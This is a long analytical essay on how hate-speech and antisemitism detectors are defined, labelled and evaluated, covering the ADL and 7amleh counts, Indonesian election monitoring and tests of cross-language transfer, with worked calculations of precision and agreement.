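Much of the argument about antisemitism detectors concerns the working definition that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2016. It describes antisemitism as a perception of Jews that may take the form of hatred, and gives eleven examples, seven of which concern Israel. These seven include claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, comparing Israeli policy with that of the Nazis, and holding Israel to standards not expected of other democracies. Under the definition, criticism of Israel similar to that of any other country is not antisemitic, and whether the examples are antisemitic depends on the overall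 context.

Supporters of the examples about Israel argue that some people say "Zionists" when they mean Jews, that denying a state only to Jews is itself discrimination, and that annotators might miss both without the examples. Critics reply that the examples treat political positions as hatred. Kenneth Stern, the main drafter of the definition, has opposed using it to restrict speech at universities. In 2021, about 200 scholars signed an alternative, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, under which boycotting Israel or comparing it with apartheid is not antisemitic in itself.

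Jewish Voice for Peace's *The ADL is not a credible source on antisemitism and racism* goes further, claiming that the IHRA definition makes anyone who opposes the Israeli government's oppression of Palestinians an antisemite. This misdescribes the definition, which explicitly allows ordinary criticism of Israel, but annotators could still apply its examples too broadly.

The same group accuses ADL of spending millions of dollars to get the definition written into law. However, an ADL speaker quoted in Tel Aviv University's *The 14th International TAU Seminar on Contemporary Antisemitism* said ADL had not adopted it for its own purposes. In its statistics on antisemitic incidents, ADL does not count criticism of Israel but may count hostility to Zionists at public events, because many American Jews see their connection to Israel as part of their identity. It is unclear whether the classifier's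 labellers followed the same rule, since ADL has not published their guide with its results.

### Two sentences under both schemes

7amleh's definition covers violent content and hate speech. Violent content creates an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence, including by hoping for harm or approving of violent acts. Hate speech is discriminatory or pejorative language about people because of their identity, which includes nationality and political opinion. ADL's guide is unpublished, so the following comparison uses the IHRA definition in its place.

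The sentence "Israel's founding idea was racist" is close to one of the IHRA examples, so an annotator would probably label it antisemitic unless the context suggested otherwise. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, the sentence alone would not be enough for that label. Under 7amleh's definition, it is neither violent content nor hate speech, because it criticises a state, not its people, and does not approve of violence.

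The IHRA definition does not cover a post saying "The army was right to go into Gaza," since the post expresses no view of Jews. 7amleh's annotators could count it as approval of violence, although a strict annotator might object that it creates no imminent risk. 7amleh has not published a rule for such cases.

Neither scheme covers ordinary criticism of a policy or an army, such as "Israel should stop building settlements" or "The army should leave Gaza." But a broad reading of either definition would include opinions common on the other side of the conflict. A detector trained on labels that follow the broad reading would count more hate whenever people argued more about the war.

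Both kinds of data show signs of this risk. Steffen and colleagues used comments that experts had labelled under a scheme based on the IHRA definition. The words "israel", "apartheid" and "jews" stood out most in the English comments labelled antisemitic. A classifier could learn to treat "apartheid" as a sign of antisemitism, even in a post the experts would have considered harmless. In 7amleh's 2024 data, the largest category was political motives, which includes opposition to a political group, so a hostile post about Hamas could fall into it.

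### Should an interested party define the offence?

The ADL defends Israel publicly, and 7amleh campaigns for Palestinian rights and describes the war in Gaza as genocide. Both get more attention when their counts are high, and both set the definition and threshold that determine the counts. Even without cheating, staff who decide hundreds of borderline cases may tend to decide them in the same direction.

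7amleh makes a similar objection to other people's detectors. Qadi criticises German authorities for using AI to find antisemitic content, arguing that their definitions cover some criticism of Israel and that the tools often miss context. The same objections could apply to 7amleh's own count. Like Amnesty's survey, the count is not used to remove posts, but 7amleh also asks platforms to detect and remove violent Hebrew content automatically and consistently.

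The best reply is that the platforms are interested parties too. They pay for moderation, earn money from posts that attract attention, and choose which figures to publish. Meta reported that it acted on 10.6 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook in the third quarter of 2022 and found over 90% of them before any user complained. That percentage leaves out everything the company missed. In an earlier internal document leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee estimated that the company was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech on the site.

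ADL adds that targeted communities know things that companies do not, and *To Stop Online Hate, Big Tech Must Let Those Being Targeted* (The Algemeiner, 2022) makes this case for the index. But the argument supports letting Jews and Palestinians label posts more than it supports letting either group's advocates publish totals that nobody else can check.

### What outsiders would need to see

Steffen and colleagues point out that researchers outside ADL cannot easily run its classifier or test it on other data. Even without releasing their models, ADL and 7amleh could publish their labelling guides, including their rules on Zionists, soldiers and the existence of states. They could also report how many posts they collected, how many the model flagged, and how many of those human reviewers confirmed. They should measure precision and recall on a random sample and give separate figures for posts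 about Israel or its army, where a disputed definition matters most.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that monitors extremism, tested its antisemitism classifier against a random sample of hand-coded posts and reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.85. ISD based the classifier on the IHRA definition. The figures measure how well it follows ISD's reading of that definition, so they do not help anyone who rejects that reading.

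A project at Indiana University dealt with this second problem. Its annotators labelled 6,495 tweets under the IHRA definition and could record when they disagreed with the definition, according to IHRA's *Using Artificial Intelligence*. They judged 18% of the tweets antisemitic. The team published the labels and the tweets' ID numbers, so critics can relabel the tweets that are still online.

ADL could have done the same with its 274 tweets, since Twitter allowed researchers to share tweet IDs. ADL and 7amleh could also each give a few hundred flagged posts to annotators chosen by the other and to a third group with no ties to either. All three groups would probably agree on a smaller number of hateful posts, but the platforms would find that number much harder to dismiss.

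## Election monitoring in Indonesia, 2023 to 2025

The Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI), an association that campaigns for press freedom, and the Data & Democracy Research Hub at Monash University, Indonesia, together monitored the campaign for the presidential election of February 2024, then the regional elections that November. Unlike the ADL and 7amleh, they published their labelling guide, thousands of labelled texts and the size of each training set, so outsiders can follow how they arrived at their counts.

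### Labels from the targeted groups

*IndoToxic2024* (Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset from the national election. The researchers held a focus group with representatives of communities targeted in earlier elections: disabled people, LGBTQ+ people, Chinese Indonesians, Ahmadiyya and Shia Muslims, Catholics and other Christians. The discussion helped them choose search terms, which include slurs but also ordinary words such as "kristen" (Christian) and "gila" (crazy). They used these terms to collect posts from X, Facebook and Instagram, and articles from a fact-checking site, between September 2023 and January 2024.

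Each community also proposed people to label the texts. The researchers recruited 18 annotators, added one member of their own team, and recorded ten characteristics of each, including religion, ethnicity, disability and presidential vote. They paid 1.5 million rupiah per 1,000 texts; the average monthly wage in Indonesia is about 3.5 million.

The paper uses the definition of hate speech from Indonesia's National Human Rights Commission, which covers communication motivated by hatred of people's identities and intended to incite violence, death or social unrest. But annotators used a codebook to judge whether a text was "toxic", a label that also covers harsh or impolite comments that make people want to leave a discussion. "Drive out the Orvans" and "The minister is an idiot" could therefore get the same label. Annotators could choose more than one type for each toxic text, and of the 6,894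 toxic entries, they marked 3,140 as insults, 2,837 as threats or incitement, and only 1,061 as attacks on identity.

The annotators needed three rounds of training, with 449 texts in all, to reach an agreement of 0.61. This figure is Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa. In the earlier example of kappa, two annotators agreed on 85 of 100 posts, with one calling 25 posts hateful and the other 20, and their kappa was 0.57. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of posts they call hateful, here 0.225. This makes 0.35 by chance instead of kappa's 0.65:

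AC1 = (0.85 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.77

Susanto and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be very low when nearly all posts are harmless, even if annotators rarely disagree. The choice is reasonable, but it means their AC1 of 0.61 cannot be compared with the kappa of 0.7 that the Finnish team required.

### Where the 0.78 came from

Susanto and colleagues fine-tuned IndoBERTweet, a language model trained on Indonesian tweets, and report a macro-F1 of 0.78. They used 5,352 of their own texts, about 28,000 from a private collection of the Centre for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an Indonesian think tank, and 1,325 hateful texts written by GPT-3.5. With only their public dataset, IndoToxic2024, the macro-F1 was 0.718. An NGO using the public data would probably get a score closer to 0.718.

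The macro-F1 of 0.78 may also be mislabelled. The model's accuracy was 0.89 on data that was one quarter hateful, which is too high for that macro-F1. If 0.78 is instead the F1 for the hateful category alone, it fits the accuracy, and the macro-F1 would be about 0.85.

### What the annotators' backgrounds changed

Male annotators labelled 19.3% of their texts toxic, and female annotators 13%. Only six annotators were men, so one or two strict men could have caused much of the gap. Agreement was 0.54 among men, 0.61 among women, and 0.58 between men and women. If gender strongly shaped the judgments, agreement between men and women should have been lower than agreement within either group.

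The researchers also trained models on the labels of one religious group and tested them on another's.

| Labels used for training | F1 on non-Muslims' labels | F1 on Muslims' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Muslims' | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Muslims' | 0.628 | 0.660 |

The study correctly concludes that each model did worse on the other group's labels than on those of the group it was trained on. But the model trained on Muslims' labels also predicted non-Muslims' labels better than the model trained on non-Muslims' labels did. The Muslim annotators may simply have labelled more consistently, so these results are weak evidence that the two groups had different ideas of hate speech.

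Some texts split the annotators sharply. One said that the Christians still living in Gaza were being evicted and killed. All three Christian annotators called it hate speech and none of the ten others did, perhaps because the Christian annotators were reacting to the violence it described. However, the researchers found these examples by ranking texts on how divisive they were, and with hundreds of texts and ten recorded characteristics, a few splits like this would occur by chance.

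Including information about the annotator in a model's input had mixed results. GPT-3.5, which got no training examples, improved when the prompt described the person whose label it had to predict. The fine-tuned IndoBERTweet's score fell from 0.718 to 0.672, probably because the extra details divided the data into small groups. Ahmadiyya annotators, for example, contributed only 346 labels. IndoBERTweet's score rose to 0.755 when its input included the community a text was about.

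### One annotator or several

The team then enlarged the project to 29 annotators. Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Labeled Dataset for Indonesian Discourse*, report 28,477 different texts, so the earlier figure of 43,692 is probably a count of labels, with some texts counted several times. The new dataset also marks polarising texts, which deepen the divide between political groups. About half of the toxic texts were polarising, but only a quarter of the polarising texts were toxic. Monitors who used a hate-speech detector to measure division would therefore miss most of it.

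Because 55% of the texts had only one annotator, the researchers could test how the number of annotators affects a detector. The table shows how well IndoBERTweet found toxic texts.

| Texts used for training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Labelled by one person | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Labelled by several people, majority vote | 0.63 | 0.77 |

A detector trained on one person's labels missed half of the toxic texts, while one trained on majority votes missed about a quarter but raised more false alarms. When both training sets had the same share of toxic texts, recall (the share of toxic texts detected) was still lower for the first detector, at 0.46 against 0.69. The choice of model made much less difference. Three fine-tuned models had macro-F1 scores between 0.776 and 0.791, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.776 with only a prompt.

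The researchers dropped every text on which the annotators split evenly. Their counts imply that this removed about 1,850 texts, almost as many as the 2,156 that a majority judged toxic. *From Languages to Geographies* describes a similar practice in a 2017 project on the Jakarta governor's election. Three students of different religions, ethnic backgrounds and genders labeled each tweet, and the project excluded any tweet on which they disagreed. It reported perfect agreement on the remaining 713. Both projects recruited annotators with different views, then discarded many of the texts on which they disagreed.

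### The national dashboard

AJI published the national results on its website during the campaign. Monash University, Indonesia's *Rising Levels of Hate Speech on Social Media During the 2024 Election* describes a public dashboard that showed 51% of the hate speech on X, 45% on Facebook and 3% on Instagram. Several national news outlets reported on it.

Across the campaign, the monitors classed 13.8% of 1.45 million texts as toxic, or about 200,000. CSIS had found 1.35% in 800,000 texts from 2019. Susanto and colleagues call this a tenfold increase and, in their 2024 paper, say it happened within two years. Online hatred may well have grown, but the two projects collected and classified their texts separately, so searching for more offensive words or using a detector that flags more readily could have produced the same jump.

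### Five provinces, five models

For the regional elections, the monitors chose four provinces that the state election supervisor, Bawaslu, had rated as vulnerable, and added West Sumatra because of hate speech there in 2020. Ten journalists and social science lecturers, two for each province, labelled texts about their own province's elections (Idris, Wijaya and colleagues, 2025, *Report on Hate Speech Monitoring in The 2024 Indonesia Regional Elections*).

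Local knowledge was useful. Some of the comments against Illiza Sa'aduddin Djamal, a candidate for mayor of Banda Aceh, were in Acehnese and said that Islam forbids women to lead. Someone from Jakarta might not have understood them. However, Idris and colleagues acknowledge that their limited knowledge of local languages left them with mostly Indonesian texts.

They then fine-tuned IndoBERTweet separately for each province. The table shows each model's training data and the number of texts counted as hate speech in that province during the monitoring.

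| Province | Toxic training texts | Harmless training texts | Toxic share of training texts | Counted as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Maluku | 2,650 | 4,043 | 40% | 1,577 |
| West Sumatra | 1,770 | 5,310 | 25% | 1,549 |
| Aceh | 1,165 | 2,013 | 37% | 8,367 |
| West Nusa Tenggara | 149 | 447 | 25% | 2,005 |
| West Java | 43 | 129 | 25% | 7,282 |

The team kept a text for training only if both annotators gave it the same label. This removed careless mistakes, but also the borderline cases, which the models still had to judge during the monitoring. The test texts came from the same cleaned set, so the scores were probably too high, as in Turkey, where detectors did worse once the test included disputed tweets.

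The team also limited the harmless texts to three times the number of toxic ones. A model trained on very few toxic texts can score well by calling almost everything harmless. Making at least a quarter of the texts toxic leads the model to flag more readily, which improves recall but adds false alarms. The limit also inflates measured precision. The 2025 model trained on national data had a precision of 0.69 in a test where a quarter of the texts were toxic, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. In a stream where 2% of the texts were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.12.

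The report publishes the scores by province only as an image, which shows accuracy, macro-F1 and the F1 of each category. Readers would have to calculate recall and the false-positive rate themselves. Any score for West Java would mean little because the test sets were so small. The team trained on four fifths of the texts and tested on the rest, five times over, so each test contained only eight or nine toxic texts. Missing one more of them would lower recall in that test by about 12 percentage points.

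Separate models make sense if people in each province use different insults, but splitting the data left the West Java model with almost nothing to learn from. The team does not report trying a single model for all five provinces, which would have had 5,777 toxic texts. The team could also have given West Java's texts to a general-purpose model with a written definition of toxicity, since GPT-4o nearly matched the fine-tuned models on national data. Anyone adapting a detector to another country also has to choose between local examples and more data.

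### A ranking that changed

The ranking of provinces by count also changed between the interim and final results. ANTARA's *Meredam ujaran kebencian dalam pilkada*, a commentary from Indonesia's state news agency, gives interim results up to 23 November 2024, with West Java first, followed by Aceh, West Sumatra, North Maluku and West Nusa Tenggara. In the final report, Aceh was first and West Sumatra last.

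New posts can't explain this, because the interim results covered 185,083 texts and the final ones 185,080. The team may have retrained its models or changed how it assigned texts to provinces. Idris and colleagues also give a total of 7,282 for West Java but a figure of 19,322 in a passage about a peak on 26 August. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier version.

In North Maluku, the two annotators agreed that 2,650 texts were toxic, yet the final count for the whole province is 1,577. West Sumatra's figures are inconsistent in the same way. The totals may leave out the hand-labelled texts, or some of the training texts may have come from other searches, but the report does not explain the discrepancy.

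Bawaslu's West Java office did its own online monitoring. According to ANTARA, its findings included 12 cases of hate speech on Instagram and one on X, and it referred all its findings to the communications ministry. These cases cannot be compared with the 7,282 texts, because the office collected cases for the authorities, while the model counted every text it classified as toxic. Idris and colleagues recommend that Bawaslu build its own monitoring tools or work with civil society organisations that already have them.

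### What 10.34% measures

Across X and TikTok, the monitors collected 479,350 texts, and their models flagged 49,587 (10.34%). The team collected only texts that matched its searches, so this percentage doesn't measure the share of hate speech on either platform. Suppose people in a province write a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are hateful. A search for insults returns 20,000 posts, 4,000 of them hateful (20%). If the monitors also search for the candidates' names, they might get another 80,000 posts, 1,000 of them hateful, and the share would fall to 5% even though the posts in the province haven't changed.

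The Indonesian team searched for candidates' names and election terms, and also for hateful expressions about vulnerable groups. The second search returned more than half of the texts. The team excluded reposts and texts of fewer than four words, and could not retrieve comments from TikTok videos that had more than 100. The collection therefore leaves out many short insults and the busiest TikTok discussions.

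Even for the collected texts, 10.34% is the share that the models flagged, not the share that was hateful. A detector flags some of the hateful texts, according to its recall, and some of the harmless ones, according to its false-positive rate. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the general form of the correction used above for pari:

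true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The following table applies it to the 10.34%, assuming a recall of 0.80. The rates are illustrative, not measurements of the Indonesian models.

| Specificity | Estimated true share | Hateful texts among the 479,350 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10.7% | about 51,000 |
| 0.95 | 7.1% | about 34,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 2,400 |
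| 0.89 | below zero | impossible |

At a specificity of 0.95, the calculation is (0.1034 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0534 / 0.75, or about 7%. At 0.90, false alarms alone would account for almost all the flags. Recall matters less; with specificity at 0.95, the result would be 9.7% for a recall of 0.60 and 6.3% for a recall of 0.90.

The 2025 model's false-positive rate of about 10% corresponds to the third row. The true share of toxic texts is probably higher than that row's 0.5%, though. The annotators agreed that 5,777 texts were toxic, more than twice as many as 0.5% would give if those texts came from the same collection. Many harmless texts in the full collection may also have been easier to recognise than those in the test. The monitors could have people label a few hundred flagged and a few hundred unflagged texts, chosen at random from the 479,350, which would give a much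 better estimate than any assumption about error rates.

### Insults between candidates

The regional report adopts the UN's definition, under which hate speech attacks people because of who they are, and states that criticism of politicians is legitimate. But the five categories the team used to apply the definition include profanity, which covers language that most people would find offensive, and insults meant to humiliate anyone. The annotators' labels break down as follows:

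| Category | Share of hate speech |
|---|---|
| Insult | 65.65% |
| Attack on identity | 15.22% |
| Profanity | 11.56% |
| Threat or incitement to violence | 5.89% |
| Sexual attack | 1.66% |

Most of the insults were aimed at candidates. If the same proportions hold for the flagged texts, about 7,500 of them attacked someone's identity, which is 1.6% of all the texts collected. The report found no specific target group in nearly three quarters of the flagged texts (35,999).

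Some examples are hard to fit under any definition of hate speech. The report's list for the Aceh governor's election includes a comment that smart people must have voted for candidate 01, and another that a candidate who cannot read the Quran is unfit to govern a province under Islamic law. The second comment applies a religious test to a politician but does not attack a religious group.

Still, insults to a candidate can hurt a whole group. LGBTQ+ people were the named group with the most flagged texts (4,779), mostly because of the election for governor of Jakarta, which was not one of the five provinces. Opponents portrayed the candidate Ridwan Kamil as gay, using his 2016 remark that people's sexual orientation did not bother him. He defended himself by saying that he had opposed LGBTQ+ behaviour since 2018. Idris and colleagues argue that this left LGBTQ+ people more vulnerable, since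 even the target of the attack now opposed them. Likewise, calling a candidate "blind" or "idiot" uses disability as an insult, and 5,581 flagged texts contained such words.

These are good reasons to count insults that rely on an identity, but not every insult. Umati and XtremeSpeech had already separated the two by discarding ordinary political abuse or keeping it in a lower category. A rule based on rudeness can also miss polite exclusion. A voter in North Maluku apologised and wrote, without using an offensive word, that people there did not want a woman as leader. The annotators recognised the comment as an attack on identity, but a model trained mostly on insults may miss similar ones.

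The choice also affects how people use the figures. ANTARA's commentary begins with the monitors' ranking of provinces, then calls for firm and fair enforcement of Indonesia's law on electronic information. Idris and colleagues had asked the government for public education based on human rights, not solely on the legal consequences of hate speech. If two thirds of the hate speech consists of insults, mostly against candidates, a crackdown justified by the total could protect politicians from their critics.

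## Tests of transfer across languages and countries, 2021 to 2026

The monitors in West Java had only 43 toxic texts to train a detector on. Such a team can label more local posts, which takes time, or use a detector trained elsewhere. Researchers call the second option zero-shot transfer, which means using a model on a language, country or task for which it has had no labelled examples. Since 2021 they have tested it by changing the country, dataset or language, and by running detectors on random samples of real traffic.

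### The same labels in four countries

XtremeSpeech suits such a test because fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya sorted passages into the same three categories. Maronikolakis and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT on each country's passages, then tested each version on passages from all four. Each cell in the table gives the share of exclusionary passages that the model labelled correctly, then the share of dangerous ones.

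| Trained on | Tested on Brazil | Tested on Germany | Tested on India | Tested on Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0% / 35% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Germany | 19% / 0% | 74% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 22% / 0% |
| India | 5% / 32% | 37% / 0% | 4% / 74% | 35% / 9% |
| Kenya | 0% / 3% | 7% / 0% | 8% / 32% | 35% / 24% |

The Brazilian model labelled every foreign passage derogatory, the mildest category, which made up 93% of its training data. The German model never identified a dangerous passage because its training data contained almost none. The Indian model identified 32% of Brazil's dangerous passages, close to the Brazilian model's 35%, but it also put 36% of Brazil's derogatory passages in a harsher category. By the dataset's counts, that is about seven dangerous passages found and about 170 false alarms.

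Individual scores are unreliable. The Indian model recognised 4% of India's own exclusionary passages in this test but 46% in a check on other held-out passages. The Kenyan model's scores on Kenyan data match those the paper gives elsewhere for a different model. The paper gives 47% and 55% for multilingual BERT, which would make the losses in Kenya look larger.

Part of the drop could come from the change of language, so the researchers repeated the test with only the English passages from India and Kenya. The model trained on Kenyan English recognised 55% of Kenya's dangerous passages, while the one trained on Indian English recognised none. In India, the Indian model recognised 69% of the exclusionary passages and the Kenyan model 4%. A shared language did not help these models much, though the English subsets are small.

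### Two Hebrew corpora

Hamad and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the language and changing the dataset. They collected 15,881 Hebrew tweets with 55 keywords, including "Gaza", "settler" and "rockets". Three Palestinian graduate students in Haifa, who spoke Arabic and Hebrew, divided the labelling among themselves, and an expert reviewed their labels. Only 1,200 tweets were offensive, so the researchers combined them with 1,300 harmless ones for training and testing. They compared this set with 2,026 Hebrew Facebook comments that another team had labelled. The table shows the accuracy of AlephBERT, a BERT model for Hebrew.

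| Trained on | Tested on the tweets | Tested on the Facebook comments |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 68% | 69% |
| Facebook comments | 57% | 86% |

The tweet-trained model scored 69% on the Facebook comments, while the comment-trained model scored 57% on the tweets. The paper suggests that training on the tweets therefore makes a model more general. But the tweets were harder for every model, including the one trained on them, so it is fairer to compare each score with that of the model trained on the test corpus. The tweet-trained model was 17 points behind on the comments, and the comment-trained model was 11 points behind on the tweets. Labelling every tweet harmless would score 52%, so 57% is close to useless.

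Hamad and colleagues attribute this to different sources and, most likely, different guidelines. Their annotators marked a tweet as violent if it endorsed physical harm, "regardless of the reason". They applied both the violence and hate labels to a tweet calling for deportation, the demolition of houses and life sentences for Palestinians. Under another guideline, the same tweet might count as a harsh opinion about punishment.

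Each tweet had only one original annotator, the researchers could not measure agreement between annotators, and they write that native Hebrew speakers would have been ideal.

When a model performs worse on another country's data, the drop can come partly from differences between the datasets. XtremeSpeech limits this problem by using the same categories for every country, but each country's fact-checkers chose their own passages from different platforms.

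### From one language to another

For *Multilingual HateCheck*, native speakers adapted HateCheck's posts to ten languages instead of translating them literally. The tests cover seven groups per language, chosen to fit the setting, such as lower-caste people for Hindi. The researchers fine-tuned one multilingual model on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and tested it on all ten languages. The table covers eight of them.

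| Language | Used in training | Macro-F1 | Correct on posts quoting hate to condemn it | Correct on positive posts about a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Yes | 0.696 | 38% | 81% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 0.685 | 22% | 67% |
| Mandarin | No | 0.715 | 44% | 76% |
| German | No | 0.689 | 32% | 59% |
| French | No | 0.676 | 23% | 56% |
| Polish | No | 0.662 | 61% | 74% |
| Arabic | No | 0.594 | 10% | 48% |
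| Hindi | No | 0.581 | 17% | 40% |

The model did about as well in German and French as in Italian and Portuguese, partly because it was mediocre even in the languages it was trained on. It had scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on ordinary test tweets in those languages, but the targeted posts revealed weaknesses that those tweets had not. In Spanish, it missed more than half of the hateful posts that contained slurs.

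In Arabic and Hindi, the model flagged too many posts as hateful. It marked 60% of the positive Hindi posts about a group as hateful, apparently because they named the group. An NGO that used it to monitor hatred of a Hindi-speaking minority would collect many of that minority's own positive posts.

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) covered more pairs of languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B) separately on datasets in 14 languages and tested each version on all of them. The table gives some of the pairs.

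| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of a model trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Urdu | Bengali | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| English | French | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| English | German | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Bengali | German | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Of the factors the researchers measured, similarity between the languages best predicted how well a detector transferred. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian detected hate speech in Persian better than the model trained on Persian, which had only about 2,000 training texts. The researchers hypothesize that shared culture explains some of the remaining pattern.

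Good results in Turkish did not reliably carry over to Azerbaijani, a similar language, in Alizada and Dubossarsky's test. About half the texts in most of the 14 test sets were hateful, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. A model that flagged nothing would get a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on such a set, so the 0.38 for Chinese to Arabic is only slightly better.

### Which countries a dataset represents

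A language label such as "Arabic" or "English" doesn't show which countries the posts came from. *From Languages to Geographies* used location tags and user profiles to find the home countries of people whose tweets appear in published hate-speech datasets. Most authors in the English datasets were in the United States or Britain. Jordan dominated the Arabic datasets, and Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish ones. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria, Colombia and Peru were underrepresented relative to their numbers of speakers.

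The reasons differ by language. In English, each country's share of the data closely follows its share of Twitter users (a correlation of 0.99), so the imbalance largely comes from the platform. Jordan dominates the Arabic data because the creators of the largest dataset looked for users there, and Chile is prominent because one team searched with Chilean expressions. Those decisions were sensible for a Jordanian or Chilean project, but they cause problems when someone in Algeria uses the Arabic data as if it represented the whole language.

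The study could determine the author's location for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, against 52% for Arabic, so its findings on where the English posts came from are less certain. Its finding that none of the English datasets stated the origin of both its posts and its annotators doesn't depend on those locations. In one of these datasets, 48% of the paid workers who labelled English tweets were from Venezuela.

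### Why detectors fail away from home

The simplest failure occurs when a word means something else in the new setting. The Hausa for "How are you?" contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on HateXplain's American posts gave very high hate scores to Nigerian tweets with this greeting. Meanings can also differ within a country. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria and can be an insult in the south.

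Detectors also miss hate speech against groups that were absent from their training data. The Fulani are a frequent target in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain, where most English data come from. But a model trained only on hatred of Fulani herders does badly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. The Hrant Dink Foundation's Arabic detector may have a similar gap if it learned mainly from tweets about refugees.

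*HateDay* measured this mismatch on random tweets from eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Hatred of political groups made up 66% of the hate in German, and hatred of religious groups made up 41% in India. Detectors did better in languages and countries where the targets of hate in published datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled posts was not significantly linked to performance. The sample of twelve languages and countries is small, but the result supports asking who is under attack before deciding how many posts to label.

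Many people mix languages when they write. Of XtremeSpeech's 5,181 Kenyan passages, only 405 were purely in Swahili, while 2,695 were in English and 2,081 mixed the two, so a Swahili detector would be unsuitable for most of them. Spelling also makes detection harder. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, the model detected 61% of hateful Arabic posts written in Arabizi, a chat alphabet, compared with 86% of those with accepted alternative spellings. Its Hindi posts were in Latin script, which may partly explain the poor Hindi result. For Hindi, *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual tests to those in HateCheck, and every model it tested did very poorly on them.

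Politics can change a word's meaning after a detector has been trained. According to Maronikolakis and colleagues, the Brazilian word "ucranizar" originally referred to Brazilians of Ukrainian descent, but people on the right now use it to denounce opponents as communists. It was among the words that most influenced the model's decisions on Brazilian passages. A model trained before the change would not have learned this use. Training on newer posts could teach it, but the model may then flag too many posts about Ukraine.

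Two projects can also interpret a post the same way but label it differently. *HateDay* gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of hate speech because its definition covers attacks on political groups. HateCheck's definition covers only groups with characteristics such as religion, race or gender, so it excludes a party's supporters. A model that applied HateCheck's definition perfectly would miss much of the German hate in the random tweets.

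Finally, hate is rarer in some countries than in others. In the same random samples, 1.7% of Indian tweets and 0.2% of Kenyan tweets were hateful. A detector that found 60% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones in both countries would have a precision of 34% in India and 6% in Kenya. Staff would read about three flagged tweets for each hateful one in India and about 18 in Kenya.

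### How people in different countries label the same post

Some of these losses come from posts that people in the two countries would also label differently, so they are not errors in the ordinary sense. *From Languages to Geographies* cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2023), who had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same English posts. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56% of the posts. Many disagreements came from different readings of sarcasm or from divisive topics.

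In a similar study, Bui and colleagues (2025) prepared 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin and recruited annotators from a different country for each language. On average, annotators from two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%.

A detector that reproduced the American labels exactly would match the Indian labels on only 67% of the memes, and better software would not change that. Both studies also found that general-purpose models matched labels from the United States or similar English-speaking countries better than labels from elsewhere. An NGO that gives such a model no definition of hate speech is therefore likely to apply another country's threshold.

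Annotators within one country also disagree, so it is easy to exaggerate differences between countries. XtremeSpeech's two Kenyan fact-checkers used the same scheme but gave the same label to only 58% of the passages they both judged. A fair study has to compare disagreement between countries with the disagreement any two groups of annotators would show. Bui and colleagues did this and found that groups from different countries agreed less than randomly mixed groups.

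### Ordinary tweets in Nigeria

Most of the tests above used collections in which hate was common. Tonneau and colleagues also labelled a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets. Their four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani, followed detailed guidelines. Only 49 tweets, or 0.16%, were hateful.

The researchers measured average precision, which describes how well a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. Suppose three posts in a collection are hateful, and the model ranks them first, fourth and tenth. The precision at those points is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.60. A model that ranked posts at random would score roughly the share of posts that are hateful, here 0.16%.

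The table compares the random sample with a sample of tweets, half of them hateful, that the tested models had ranked highly. The first four rows show the same multilingual model, XLM-T, trained on different data.

| Model and training data | Highly ranked tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-T, American posts (HateXplain) | 52% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T, Nigerian tweets about Fulani herders | 69% | 3.3% |
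| XLM-T, Nigerian tweets about protests and the 2023 election | 64% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T, 4,012 varied Nigerian tweets | 85% | 22.5% |
| BERTweet, the same 4,012 tweets | 89% | 34% |
| Perspective | 60% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 60% | 3.1% |

On real traffic, the American data were almost useless, while about 4,000 varied Nigerian tweets helped a great deal. The American data looked like a tolerable substitute only on the highly ranked tweets. Nigerian data that covered one target or a few events also did little good. With only 49 hateful tweets, the best scores are uncertain by about four points, far too little to affect this conclusion.

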